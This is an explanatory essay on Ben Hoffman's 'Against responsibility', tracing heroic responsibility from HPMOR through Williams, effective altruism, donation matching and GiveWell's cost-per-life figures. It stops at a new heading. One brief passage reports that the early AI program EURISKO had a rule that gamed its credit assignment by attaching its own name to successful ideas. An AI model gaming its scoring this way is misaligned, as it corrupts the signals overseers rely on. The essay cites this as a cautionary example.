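# Ben Hoffman's "Against responsibility": the case against taking charge of the world's outcomes

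## Heroic responsibility before 2017

Benjamin Hoffman published the essay "Against responsibility" in spring 2017 on his blog Compass Rose and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, ethics and artificial intelligence where he posts as Benquo. Hoffman attacks the belief that you are personally responsible for everything that happens, or universal responsibility for short. He argues that people who hold this belief will try to control everything, and that trying harms both them and others.

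The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Hoffman mentions neither the phrase nor the novel in his essay, but his readers made the connection. The phrase had circulated among them for more than five years by then, and they had already argued about it at length.

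### Effective altruism and the ethics behind it

Many of the same readers belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Its members give away a fixed share of their income, choose a career for its effect on the world, or compare charities by what a donation achieves, as the research group GiveWell does.

EA does not commit its members to one moral theory, but much of its reasoning resembles act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism is the version that counts everyone's well-being equally. Rule consequentialism instead holds that the right act follows the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. The difference matters for any argument about responsibility, because a rule can assign a task to one person and require everyone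 else to leave it alone.

A familiar objection to utilitarianism is that it demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also give up comparable luxuries to save a child far away. Because there is always another child to save, the argument applies again after each gift, and the giver never reaches the point of having done enough. Some utilitarians accept that morality is this demanding. Others reply that exhausted people do less good over a lifetime, so even by utilitarian standards people should rest. This dispute is about how much a person must give, while heroic responsibility adds a claim about whose fault it is when things go wrong.

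### The scene in the novel

Yudkowsky's Harry is a scientifically minded boy who arrives at a school of magic and distrusts most of the adults there. The relevant scene is in chapter 75, "Self Actualization Final, Responsibility", which was out by September 2011, when readers in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* had already reached chapter 77. Hermione Granger and several other girls have been fighting the school's bullies, who have beaten up one of the girls, Hannah. Harry has stepped in with his own scheme. Hermione tells him that she would have done "the responsible thing" by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her take care of it.

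Harry answers that this is ordinary responsibility, and that there is another kind, which one might call heroic. It means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." Following the school rules is no excuse, nor is someone else being in charge, nor is having tried your best. He adds, in the part of the speech that LessWrong's tag page *heroic responsibility* reproduces, that Hermione's job is finished only when she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls permanently.

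Hermione means the responsibility that comes with a role. A pupil who sees bullying reports it, a teacher investigates, and each is finished once she has done what her role requires. If Hannah gets hurt again, whoever neglected their part is to blame. This arrangement lets people rely on one another and stop working at the end of the day, but the bullying can continue even when everyone does their part correctly. Harry's standard fixes that problem, but it gives people no natural point at which to stop.

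In his speech, Harry sets a test for when you are done but doesn't prescribe a method. Hermione may tell McGonagall, but she can't treat telling her as the end of the matter.

It is less clear how much guilt the word "fault" carries. The producer of the novel's podcast version wrote in *(75) Production Notes* (2012) that Yudkowsky had endorsed the replies in a Reddit thread about the chapter, though not the opening post. The reply quoted in the notes drops the question of fault and says that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it." This is some evidence that Yudkowsky wanted the chapter read as being about future action, though Harry's word is still "fault". The producer still found the chapter hard, "because I am not a hero or a god."

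Harry gives his fullest defence of the word in chapter 90, when McGonagall tries to comfort him after a troll has killed Hermione. He tells her that responsibility works like the fault analysis an engineer does after a breakdown. The purpose is to change what happens next time, so it is pointless to blame a part of the system that you cannot change afterwards, like stepping off a cliff and blaming gravity. Other people, he says, will not change what they do because he blames them. He reasons that blame can change only his own actions, so all of it belongs with him.

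The argument rests on two psychological assumptions. One is that other people do not respond to blame, which is plainly untrue of many people much of the time. The other is that self-blame makes a person act better. Readers of the chapter immediately challenged the second assumption. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20*, one objected that people can change their own actions directly, without blaming themselves, and that self-blame is one of the surer ways to become depressed. The same reader thought Harry had made a category error, because we judge other people to decide whom to approach or avoid, a choice we don't have with ourselves.

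Another reader in the thread found the advice personally useful but could not find a "non-awful way" to pass it on. A third thought Yudkowsky had not defined the concept well enough to separate paying attention to the causes you can affect from feeling like a horrible person. Someone who had been present at an accident that killed a cousin recalled having no room for guilt while there was still something to do, and feeling to blame only when nothing was left to try. This reader's advice in hindsight, which keeps Harry's fault analysis but drops his self-accusation, was to take responsibility without blame by asking what exactly went wrong in one's own thinking and refusing "I'm a crappy person" as an answer.

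Yudkowsky put some of this worry into the story. In *Chapter 91*, Severus Snape, the Potions Master, visits Harry and wonders aloud whether McGonagall wants him to serve as a warning of where taking the blame for Hermione's death will lead. Harry concedes that Snape bears more responsibility for the death of Harry's mother than Harry does for Hermione's, and asks him to leave.

### Williams and negative responsibility

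A related idea appeared earlier in philosophy. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that consequentialists are committed to what he called negative responsibility, the view that if you are responsible for anything, you are as responsible for what you allow or fail to prevent as for what you do yourself. He reasoned that if only outcomes have value, it makes no basic difference whether a bad outcome is caused by you or by someone you could have stopped.

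Williams's best-known example is Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers, as a guest's privilege, to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them. On the utilitarian view, Jim should obviously shoot, and if he refuses, he is responsible for the deaths that follow. Williams was inclined to agree that Jim should shoot, but he denied that the answer is obvious. He also thought it matters to Jim's decision that the captain, not Jim, would be killing the twenty.

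Williams objected that negative responsibility undermines a person's integrity. People build their lives around commitments they take seriously, and their actions usually follow from those commitments. A utilitarian must be ready to drop any of them whenever doing so would increase total utility, which depends heavily on other people's projects. In Williams's example, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, should on this view take a job developing them, since otherwise a more zealous man will get it. Williams thought this treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the sum, and so cuts him off from his own actions.

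Harry's version goes further than the one Williams attacked. Negative responsibility makes Jim responsible for the deaths along with the captain. Harry tells Hermione that once she has reported the bullying, McGonagall is "not responsible for what happens, you are." Taken literally, this means that only Hermione is responsible. Harry's version is also a standard he holds himself to and urges on a friend, whereas Williams was examining a theory of right action. An admirer of the speech could therefore consistently share Williams's doubts about utilitarianism.

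### A nurse's objection

In 2014 a nurse who posts on LessWrong as Swimmer963 asked what would happen if someone in an ordinary job took Harry seriously. She quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on his time as a hospital intern. In his example, he mentions an odd test result to a specialist, who has never seen the patient and recommends a scan without knowing how it works. A technician performs the scan, only vaguely knowing why. A second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives it to the patient, who improves. Nobody in the chain understands the whole process, and Alexander concluded that an intern has to give up being the hero and become, at best, a very well-functioning gear.

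A nurse in such a place still has influence. Swimmer963 described pointing out problems and suggesting treatments, and doctors often followed her suggestions. Nurses may refuse to give a treatment they consider unsafe, and pharmacists question orders that look wrong. But the doctor makes the decision, and Swimmer963 did not claim to know the doctor's job better than the doctor did.

One patient showed Swimmer963 the limits of heroic responsibility. He weighed 600 pounds, his heart was failing, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. Stronger doses of diuretics risked destroying his kidneys and his hearing. He was too delirious to lie still for dialysis, and sedating him would have weakened his breathing. A ventilator would probably have meant six months in hospital, so the doctor put it off as long as possible. Swimmer963 saw the man struggle for breath twelve hours a day, while the doctor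 saw him for five minutes, and she gave his suffering more weight than the doctor did. She looked for an option that no one had thought of but didn't find one, and holding herself responsible for the outcome would not have given her a better treatment. He went onto the ventilator in the end anyway.

She worried more about the effect on other people. She predicted that if average people under average conditions adopted heroic responsibility as a virtue, they would all get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. She thought her colleagues were competent and caring, but expected them to take the idea as an insult or burn out trying to follow it. So she decided not to tell them about it, although she had absorbed it herself and thought she would probably leave nursing as a result. It bothered her that the advice might be good for only a few people.

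A commenter attributed the burnout to the kind of work nurses do. Someone inventing a technology that benefits everyone only has to succeed once, so they can put everything into it and then stop. Nurses have to care for the sick every shift, so a nurse who is willing to work 24 hours whenever patients need it, regardless of the toll, will have to do it again the next day. The commenter doubted that anyone could be heroic about such work without giving up nursing to address the root causes.

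Yudkowsky's own contribution fits this distinction rather well. His partner had seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that comes in the dark months, and was spending the winter in Chile. He was waiting for 25 LED spotlights from China to aim at her ceiling as an artificial sky. He did not think he would have done either thing without "that strange concept of responsibility", and he observed that huge numbers of people have the disorder but hardly any go to such lengths. This is a good example of what the stance can do, but he could also tackle the problem as a single project, with no colleagues to work around and no doctor in charge.

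The objection to heroic responsibility that applies most to hospitals is that an organisation of that size needs clear rules about who answers for what. If Alice makes a mistake and everyone is responsible for everything, then Bob, Carol and Dan are also at fault for not stopping her, and blaming anyone in particular loses its point. Letting everyone reopen every decision would also paralyse the hospital. A defender replied that this describes heroic responsibility done badly. Someone who takes responsibility for everything must consider the damage that meddling does to the institution, and will sometimes have to let others make mistakes. If punishing particular people for particular mistakes works, a heroically responsible person should want to keep that rule.

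The reply is consistent, but it saves the idea by making it depend on very good judgement about when to interfere. The same difficulty arose when one critic said that Harry should have informed McGonagall, monitored the situation and escalated if the bullying continued. Defenders agreed and called that plan an excellent example of heroic responsibility, since ordinary responsibility stops at informing her. The critic replied that a slogan has to be judged by what people do when they hear it, and that "you've got to get the job done no matter what" sounds like an order to do it yourself. On this view, people usually lack a sense of when the system is about to fail. The critic's example was the Penn State child abuse scandal, in which a witness reported an assault to his superiors and, as the critic told it, took no further action when nothing significant came of it. The critic thought such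 a person needed to know that the proper channels would not work in this case. A defender can fairly answer that people who consider their part done have little reason to check whether the channels are working.

Temperament explained only some of the disagreement. The critic, who had an anxiety disorder, estimated that roughly 10 to 18% of adults have one and said that such people hear Harry's speech as an instruction to blame themselves for everything, which gives them no guidance. One defender reported a similar disposition but the opposite experience. This defender found Hermione's position unbearable, saying that anyone who trusts institutions to keep their promises will be disappointed repeatedly, and was relieved to give up that trust. The same defender considered both taking on too much and complete negligence to be forms of irresponsibility.

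One commenter addressed people who accept heroic responsibility but have no bullies to fight. About 1.8 people die every second, the commenter pointed out, so nobody can ever completely fulfil this responsibility. The commenter suggested starting with the people who are easiest to save, using GiveWell's advice. Another reader thought that most people would exercise heroic responsibility through effective altruism, pooling resources so that a smaller, more reliable group could improve the world directly. This reader called insisting on helping in person "statistical murder."

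## The essay's first step: from responsibility to control

Hoffman, who had worked for GiveWell, was writing about people he knew. He thought utilitarian reasoning at its best produced careful work on trade-offs, such as Katja Grace's analysis of when to be a vegetarian. At its worst, he wrote in *Against responsibility*, it left some people agonising over whether they could ethically buy a cup of coffee. Others used the greater good to justify saying things that were not quite true, or claiming more and more resources without a matching record of improving lives. Hoffman attributed both problems to people's tendency to try to control whatever they take responsibility for.

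### Why nothing is yours

Hoffman found two moral claims in the way these people applied utilitarianism. The first is universal responsibility. The second is that nobody may keep a private perspective, so people must judge everything from a standpoint that everyone shares and may not give their own lives and tastes extra weight just for being their own.

Hoffman derives the ban on private perspectives from universal responsibility. If you are responsible for everything and obliged to act on it, and a few thousand dollars can reliably save a life, then "in some sense nothing is yours." The money you spent on coffee could have fed a poor family for a day, so the coffee is justified only if the few minutes it saves you produce more value than feeding that family would.

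The philosopher Stephen White independently made a similar complaint in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2017), arguing that utilitarianism "holds us responsible for too much." He thought the problem could not be the sacrifices it demands, since obeying a ban on theft or murder can also require a great sacrifice and nobody calls those bans too demanding. By "responsible" he meant that other people can reasonably ask you to justify what happened. If a swimmer drowns while nobody is watching, the lifeguard has to answer for the death but the other people on the beach do not, because only the lifeguard had a duty to watch. Utilitarianism puts everyone in the lifeguard's position towards everyone else, which is a version of Williams's negative responsibility.

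White's equivalent of the coffee example is a pair of shoes. He suggested that people resist having to think of buying shoes as choosing them over contributing to famine relief, and having to defend the purchase in those terms.

His account also shows a gap in Hoffman's derivation. Some philosophers would let people give their own interests extra weight, which in effect restores the private perspective. White replied that this permission leaves the responsibility in place. A woman who quits a hated but well-paid job to write novels may be permitted to do so, but she must still cite her own satisfaction to justify leaving other people worse off than they might be. Universal responsibility therefore doesn't by itself rule out private perspectives. To rule them out, Hoffman also needs a duty to do as much good as possible, and he assumes one when he says that the responsible person may not simply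 follow their taste.

### Puppies and malaria

So far the argument restricts only your own spending. You could accept it, live on as little as the global poor, give away the rest and leave everyone else alone. But Hoffman pointed out that other people also use their resources badly, and that if you can change this, universal responsibility requires you to.

In Hoffman's example, Alice gives to the Society to Cure Rare Diseases in Cute Puppies, and Bob gives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which does far more good per dollar. If you could choose which of them had more money, you would choose Bob. If you are Bob, the charities are still the same, so you should still want Bob to have the money. You have already given up your right to keep your own money when someone else has a stronger claim to it, so you have no principled reason to respect Alice's right to hers.

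Hoffman concluded that people will do to others whatever they are willing to do to themselves. Respect for Alice's autonomy becomes only a personal taste for moral rules, or a tactical concession because she won't follow a leader who asks too much. If Bob meets someone with better judgement, he should transfer what he can to that person instead. Either way, he ends up seeking control, for himself or for a leader he backs.

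The argument is weakest when you become Bob. Unlike a bystander, Bob gains money and influence from his ranking of the two charities, so he has reason to check his reasoning much harder. Alice can also use the same argument, with her own ranking, to conclude that Bob's money should go to her. The bystander was deciding where extra money should go, whereas Bob is considering money that Alice already has. She will resist and trust him less afterwards, and an act consequentialist has to count both against taking the money. The claim that you do to others what you do to yourself is a generalisation about psychology, and someone can live on very little without ever asking a friend to do the same.

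Still, as one reader of Hoffman's blog pointed out, at least one philosopher has defended this conclusion. Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* defends cheating and stealing to help the poor. The reader argued that several moral theories, including egalitarian ones, can lead to this position, so giving up utilitarianism would not get rid of it. Hoffman agreed that giving up utilitarianism would not be sufficient, and said that in some ways it was not necessary either.

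### Power plays and paralysis

Hoffman thought that many effective altruists tacitly accepted this reasoning, and that it explained two seemingly opposite kinds of behaviour. Some people "get their act together and make power plays," implicitly claiming a right to deceive and manipulate others for the sake of their plan. Others try to weigh the consequences of every act for the whole universe, find that they can't, and develop scrupulosity, a persistent anxiety about whether their actions are morally permissible. They are relieved when someone claims authority and tells them what to do and how much is enough.

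This makes anxious people useful to anyone with the ambition to direct other people's money and work, who can point to them as people asking for direction. Hoffman thought the right response was largely to refuse such requests. He said he was unsure how far his picture applied, but he was certain it did not describe all of effective altruism, where many people were "doing good work for good reasons."

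White's account helps explain the paralysis. He noted that on a strict utilitarian view, you can fully defend even a routine action only if you could have done nothing more for total well-being. He called this "crushing moral pressure" and considered it a burden even for someone who never has to give anything up. Someone under that pressure may stop acting without ever having tried to control anyone, so universal responsibility can cause paralysis directly. Another reader of Hoffman's blog went further and called decision paralysis a separate malady, with its own cause and a cure that doesn't require abandoning responsibility.

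Some first-hand evidence suggests that anxiety and manipulation can occur together. In the LessWrong post *On Responsibility*, a writer who had tried to pursue every promising way of improving things listed the drawbacks of feeling responsible for everything. It is hard to relax, people who all feel responsible get in each other's way, and feeling responsible for what others do can be patronising and eventually turn into manipulation. This is one person's reflection, but it connects both outcomes to the same feeling, as Hoffman did.

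One reader reasonably objected to Hoffman's advice to refuse people who ask for direction. This reader was willing to give money but not much time, relied on GiveWell's rankings, and was glad that an organisation told donors where to give. The reader was not paralysed and suspected that Hoffman had a different situation in mind. That seems right. The reader had delegated a research question to people who had spent longer on it, and could stop using GiveWell at any time. The people Hoffman worried about want someone to tell them that they have done enough, which a charity ranking cannot do.

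A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Against responsibility* proposed the name "virtue fatigue" for what happens when leaders exploit people's scruples. Scrupulous people respond to moral appeals, so others make more and more such appeals. The appeals work in the short term but eventually stop working on anyone.

### Double-counting

Hoffman also argued that universal responsibility "doesn't generalize." If each person is responsible for everything that happens, the shares of responsibility add up to far more than 100%. He referred readers to his earlier post about matching donations for an example.

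In a matching fundraiser, a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar other people give, up to some limit. Often the large donor would have given the money anyway, and GiveWell had refused to arrange matches of that kind because it would have felt dishonest. Hoffman argued that even a genuine match misleads people. Suppose a donor with $1 offers to match the next dollar given, reasoning that her offer will bring the charity $2. A second donor with $1 sees the offer and reasons the same way about his dollar. Together they take credit for $4, but the charity has received only $2. She can claim the whole $2 only if he deserves no credit, as if she had made his decision for him.

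Whether this does harm depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. If both would have bought ice cream but would rather see the charity get $2, the match gives them what they want. But Hoffman suspected that gifts more often replace other gifts, and he worked through that case with two donors, Carl and Denise.

Carl and Denise each have $1 to give away. Charity A does 3 units of good per dollar and charity B does 2. Both would normally give to A. Then B persuades Carl to offer a match. He reasons that his dollar will now bring B $2, which does 4 units of good, while giving to A would do only 3. Denise sees the offer, makes the same calculation and switches too.

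| | Carl | Denise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done if both give to A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Good done if both give to B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Good each takes credit for after the match | 4 | 4 | 8 |

They believe they have done 8 units of good, but they have done only 4, which is 2 less than if nobody had offered a match. Carl's mistake was to count Denise's dollar as a gain for B without considering what she would have done with it otherwise. The better her own choice would have been, the more good is lost through his offer, so double-counting does the most damage among people who share the same goals.

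Donors can also coordinate without a donation match. If a project needs a minimum sum to be worth starting, a charity can collect pledges and take the money only once the pledges reach that sum. Hoffman recommended this because it works by giving donors true information about the project.

A reader of Hoffman's blog objected that double-counting is only "a matter of attribution and praise" and poses no problem for consequentialist theory. The objection is correct about the theory. If Carl knows what Denise would otherwise do, he compares 4 with 6 and makes no offer, without having to add up anyone's credit. Each of them can decide what to do given how the other will act, without claiming credit that belongs to the other.

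Hoffman replied that people who double-count credit in some cases but not others can end up funding the wrong things. In the same comment he said that he was criticising how people around him applied utilitarianism, not what its best philosophers claim. His example supports that narrower point by showing how people go wrong when they use credit as a shortcut for working out consequences, but it doesn't show that universal responsibility contradicts itself.

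### What you can control

The same reader thought Hoffman had misdescribed the theory from the start. The reader said that under consequentialism you are responsible for what is within your control, because "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Someone replied that not everyone accepts this principle, since some philosophers believe in moral luck, the idea that people can deserve praise or blame for things that depended partly on chance. This is true, but it does not help Hoffman much, because the people he was criticising did not need to believe in moral luck.

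The essay itself offers a better answer. Hoffman wrote that other people's wasted resources become your responsibility if you can do something about them, so the transfer argument includes the limit from the start. The limit can even make the problem worse, because people can often choose to gain more control, by raising money or winning a position. Someone who is responsible for everything they could control then has a reason to seek that control.

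The limit doesn't settle whether more control would do any good. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Against responsibility* argued that a sensible utilitarian would usually want less control. People generally know best what makes them happy, so leaving them free to choose tends to increase well-being, and people with a common goal do better as allies. The reader thought this was arguably why John Stuart Mill and many later utilitarians were also liberals, and said that only someone with "delusions of grandeur" would try to take away other people's control in the way Hoffman described. On this view, Bob should show Alice the evidence about malaria but not try to take control of her money.

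Effective altruists had made a related point before Hoffman's essay. In February 2016 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours warned in *The value of coordination* that its readers could no longer work out their impact just by comparing what happens with and without them. That method had worked well in the early days, but the movement now had thousands of members who would adjust their behaviour to what others did. Doing good had become "a multiplayer rather than a single player game." Benjamin Todd called the older habit "single-player thinking" in a 2018 article, which the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki cites in its entry on *altruistic coordination*.

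Both sides can cite this as evidence. It suggests that Hoffman had noticed a real mistake, common enough for people inside the movement to warn against it, but also that its members could correct the mistake without giving up their aim of doing the most good.

### Who believes this?

One LessWrong reader could not tell who the essay was about. They listed the beliefs it seemed to attribute to people, including universal responsibility, the ban on private perspectives and the idea that doing good means minimising other people's agency. The reader, who loosely identified as an effective altruist, did not hold these beliefs and doubted that anyone they knew would claim to. They suggested that Hoffman argue against specific claims that specific people had made.

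Hoffman thanked the reader and said he was not accusing anyone of stating these beliefs outright. He thought that other things effective altruists often believed implied them, and gave examples:

- GiveWell should recommend some charities to the public while advising Good Ventures, a large foundation, to fund others, because the public isn't smart enough to go for the best opportunities.
- Charities should use matching donations to get people to give more.
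- You can estimate the value of a programme by assuming that it equals the cost.
- It is good to exaggerate what a programme achieves, because more people will then give to the best charities.

He said these all "ignore the opportunity cost of assuming control of other people's actions." On his blog, Hoffman added that Peter Singer often implied a couple of hundred dollars could save a life, though Singer admitted in other contexts that the true figure was at least ten times higher.

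These examples are evidence of carelessness about other people's alternatives, and in some cases of a willingness to mislead them. They are weaker evidence that universal responsibility is the cause, because charities with no interest in moral philosophy also run matches and exaggerate their results. In his own post on matching, Hoffman gave a simpler explanation. The standard fundraising methods, he argued, are the ones that work for any charity, however bad its programmes, and such methods tend to be dishonest. If that is right, an organisation could adopt them without believing anything unusual about responsibility.

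Another LessWrong commenter said that Hoffman was describing what he had seen in practice, not what must follow, and gave an example in which the responsibility, at least, was explicit. The example was the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found. By the commenter's account, Yudkowsky and others at the top felt personally responsible for the fate of the human race. For years Yudkowsky would discuss his thoughts on AI with only one other person, and even colleagues had to leave the area when the two talked. The commenter also recalled walking around New York with senior members who gathered in twos and threes to whisper and asked anyone who came too close to move away because the ideas were too dangerous to share.

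This is one person's recollection, and the reader it was addressed to had seen nothing like it among the effective altruists they knew. Secrecy alone also doesn't show a wish for control, since people who sincerely believe an idea is dangerous have a reason to keep quiet about it, whoever they think is responsible for the future. But the secrecy reportedly extended to colleagues who shared the same goal. That is stronger evidence, because people who trusted their colleagues' judgement would normally want them to be well informed.

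### The missing premise

The inference from responsibility to control leaves out that trust. Bob's reasoning works only if he treats Alice's choices as facts to predict and change. If he treats her as someone who is also trying to work out what is good, he has to consider that she may know something about her charity that he doesn't, that she may change her mind when she sees his evidence, and that she may make better decisions than he would about most other things. Swimmer963, the nurse, had deferred to her patient's doctor for this kind of reason.

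Hoffman identifies this premise himself only near the end of the essay, where he calls the whole problem a symptom of "not including other moral agents in your model of the world." His argument therefore depends on both a belief in universal responsibility and a habit of ignoring other people's judgement. It is an open question whether the belief tends to produce the habit.

The blogger Sean Goedecke links responsibility to control in *Radical responsibility means treating people like tools*, which discusses a style of leadership that tells people to take full responsibility for their circumstances and never blame anyone else. He argues that if you take all the responsibility, you share none of it. You then stop seeing the people around you as peers who might disappoint you and start treating them as assets to cultivate or liabilities to manage, as you might adjust a faulty power tool without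 blaming it. He relates this to the philosopher Peter Strawson's "objective attitude." Goedecke concedes that the approach helps leaders win, but doesn't recommend it as a general way to live.

Hoffman's argument depends on responsibility being exclusive, so that if you are responsible for something, nobody else is. Harry does claim this in his speech to Hermione, taken literally, but act consequentialism doesn't imply it. Someone who believes that they and Alice are both fully responsible for the malaria deaths has every reason to treat her as a colleague.

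In October 2017 a reader asked Hoffman whether he would also object to persuading everyone to share responsibility for the universe, since that would still be an attempt at universal control, but by many people. Hoffman answered that refusing to limit your influence is very different from trying to control outcomes in detail. He considered persuasion basically friendly if it aims to convince people only of what is true. His warning was about people who reduce others' agency so that more decisions pass through themselves. He thought even that was not always the wrong choice, though it was always "very unfortunate."

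The reader concluded that Hoffman was not against heroic responsibility, because Harry in HPMOR wants people on his team and doesn't try to make every decision himself. The reader added that Harry might fairly reduce the agency of people who clearly didn't share his values and couldn't be persuaded. Harry would presumably decide who those people were.

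## The essay's second step: the harm of control, and the alternative

Hoffman thought that overruling people usually does no good, even when done by someone who can reliably tell which people to overrule. He was criticizing control-seeking, the attempt to do good by taking over other people's decisions and resources.

### Winning first, doing good second

Hoffman argued that because other people influence most of what you care about, you will end up fighting them unless you treat them as independent agents or already rule them. Fighting them means you lose what trade and the division of labour would have produced, and each side destroys valuable things to win. Even if you win, you become a bottleneck, because too many decisions have to pass through you.

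A few months earlier, Hoffman had illustrated the bottleneck in *The humility argument for honesty* with a friend who asks for advice about an unhappy relationship. You could tell the friend to date you instead, since you can only promise your own behaviour. That might work once, but there is only one of you. People who think it irresponsible to let go of decisions try to get around this limit by building an institution they control.

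Hoffman's example was the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that worked closely with GiveWell and advised Good Ventures. It budgeted 5% of its available capital for 2016 and did not manage to give all of it away. It was hiring more people to evaluate grants, when it could have given its existing grantees more money. This fits Hoffman's description, but a foundation might also hold on to its money because it expects better opportunities later. Hoffman thought the organisation's openness about the shortfall showed good faith.

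Hoffman reduced control-seeking to a plan with two steps. You first "acquire control over everything", and then "optimize it for the good of all sentient beings." The first step helps with almost any goal, so people who want different things will all attempt it, and each one's success is a defeat for the rest. Hoffman called this a divergent strategy, one that sets people with different goals against one another. The conflict also worsens over time, because people who lose resources to you start defending what they have left and stop trusting you, which makes cooperation harder next time. Many of your rivals will be talented, so you will probably lose unless you have a massive advantage. You will spend your effort on the first step and never reach the second, so your effect on the world will come from how you sought control.

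Hoffman added that people had tried such plans many times and failed every time, but he named no cases. If he meant control over everything, the claim is true but tells us little, since nobody has ever had that. For smaller amounts of power it is false, because reformers have won elections and then passed the laws they promised. His reasoning about rivals doesn't depend on this history, but it has the difficulty that when well-meaning people withdraw from a contest for power, the other contestants remain.

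The humility post contains a partial answer. If a society has good safeguards against people who grab resources, your own attempt will probably fail. If it has none, other people have probably already grabbed them, and much of the information you would need to govern well comes from people using the same tactics as you. This is a good reason to be suspicious when manipulation seems to be working. It is a much weaker argument against someone who competes honestly for a position and can lose it again.

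### The costs to shared knowledge

To steer people, you must be able to predict them. Hoffman thought people who seek control would therefore tell simplified stories that lead to the right action, hold back information that others might misuse, and keep their allies to an agreed message.

His earlier post explains how this does harm even when nobody lies. Suppose you think you know what your friend should do about her relationship. You can lay out the considerations on both sides, and she will combine them with what she knows about her own life. She is then more likely to follow your advice if it is right than if it is wrong. Or you can leave out the drawbacks, get her to commit herself and promise to check on her in a few days. These techniques work about equally well whether your advice is good or bad, so her knowledge no longer corrects your mistakes.

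Hoffman also described getting a sore neck soon after taking up chin-ups. The only explanation he found online was neck cancer. If he had been sure of it, he could have described his symptoms to fit the diagnostic checklist and talked his doctor into treating him for it.

A commenter on the post offered a counterexample. A friend's mother had all the symptoms of a thyroid disorder, but her test results fell in a range that her doctor did not count as a disorder. It took months to reach a more senior doctor, who said she obviously had the disorder and treated her. Hoffman's advice works best when the listener will weigh what you tell them. Heroic responsibility appeals most in cases like this one, where the person in charge is wrong and an honest report has not been enough.

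Hoffman drew a further warning from EURISKO, an early AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The program generated rules of thumb, scored them by how much they contributed to good answers, and varied the best ones. Lenat noticed that one rule kept gaining in value while contributing nothing useful. Just before the program assigned credit, the rule searched for successful ideas and added its own name to their lists of contributors. Hoffman argued that if claiming credit is enough to get it, the scores no longer show what works. Carl and Denise's matched donations went wrong in a similar way.

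### Singer's figure and GiveWell's

The essay's main example of a claim used as a tool to influence people is Peter Singer's suggestion that a few hundred dollars can save a life. Hoffman argued that if the figure is meant to make people give, they can learn from it only that Singer wants them to give. Anyone who later wants to state the real cost has to use the same words, which listeners have learned to discount.

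The evidence that Singer's figures were too low is stronger than the evidence that he used them as tools. In a 1997 essay, he wrote that the price of a CD, a shirt or a night out could mean life or death for more than one person. Hoffman put the cost of saving a life at $3,400 in early 2017, and GiveWell's estimate was still a few thousand dollars in 2019, though GiveWell warned donors not to take such estimates literally. But Singer wrote his essay a decade before GiveWell existed, and he may have believed the figures available to him. The charge of using numbers as tools applies only to low figures he kept implying after he knew better.

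Hoffman returned to the subject in May 2019 in *A drowning child is hard to find*, asking how many lives anyone could save at the advertised price. About 10 million people a year were dying of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. If $5,000 could prevent each death, preventing all of them would cost $50 billion a year, which he said the largest foundations could afford for a few years. Halving the roughly 620,000 annual deaths from malaria would cost $1.55 billion a year, which the Gates Foundation could sustain almost indefinitely. He concluded that either the foundations were "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths", or somebody had greatly exaggerated the opportunity to save lives at that price. He argued that donors should read the advertised figures as "marketing copy designed to control your behavior."

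A commenter, Alexander Gordon-Brown, pointed out that Hoffman had mistaken a ten-year fall in death rates for a one-year fall, and Hoffman corrected it. Gordon-Brown also objected that Hoffman was comparing a yearly cost with foundations' total wealth. A foundation that spent everything in two or three years would have nothing left for cheap opportunities that appeared later. He added that the last cases of a disease would probably cost far more to prevent than the first. Hoffman answered that in that case only a limited number of lives could be saved at the advertised price, so the funding gap at that price was limited too.

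That is a fair point against talk of a bottomless need, but it doesn't show that the price is false. A donor can save a life for $5,000 until the cheap opportunities run out. It is still unclear why the large foundations had not already used them up. On LessWrong, where Hoffman posted a version titled *drowning children are rare*, readers discussed the policy of splitting a charity's needs evenly between one large donor and everyone else. One explanation was that the large donor expected its last dollar to do more good than a dollar spent now. The commenter who reported this found it somewhat sketchy, though less so than Hoffman did.

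The post originally went further, saying that the argument "pretty much destroys the generic utilitarian imperative to live like a monk" (quoted in jefftk's 2019 reply, *There's Lots More To Do*). This is wrong because, as Gordon-Brown pointed out, that imperative only requires that someone much worse off would gain more from your money than you do, whatever it costs to save a life.

Hoffman's other main example was GiveWell's impact page, which reported how much money GiveWell had moved to charities and how many people visited its website. He called both costs, because the money and attention came from other people, and he complained that the page didn't measure improvements in people's lives or what donors would otherwise have done. He said he was picking on GiveWell because it was unusually open, and that more secretive organisations were probably worse. He preferred the Gates Foundation's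 reporting, which covered only results in poor countries, but said the foundation "absurdly" took credit for all of the improvement.

A footnote to the essay considerably weakens the complaint. In its annual metrics report, GiveWell did examine what donors would otherwise have done with their money. According to Hoffman's summary, about a quarter of the donations GiveWell influenced had moved from other charities working in poor countries, and another quarter from charities working in rich ones. So GiveWell had studied the loss to other charities that he accused it of ignoring, but had published the results less prominently. The figures do support his warning that money moved is not the same as good done, since about half of it was already going to charity. They don't show that moving the money did harm, because that depends on whether the old charities would have used it better.

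As GiveWell grew, it had more reason to think about other funders. At a donor briefing in December 2021, a GiveWell speaker said the organisation was directing more than $100 million a year to malaria programmes and had to be aware of its role in the whole field.

### A pact among the well-meaning

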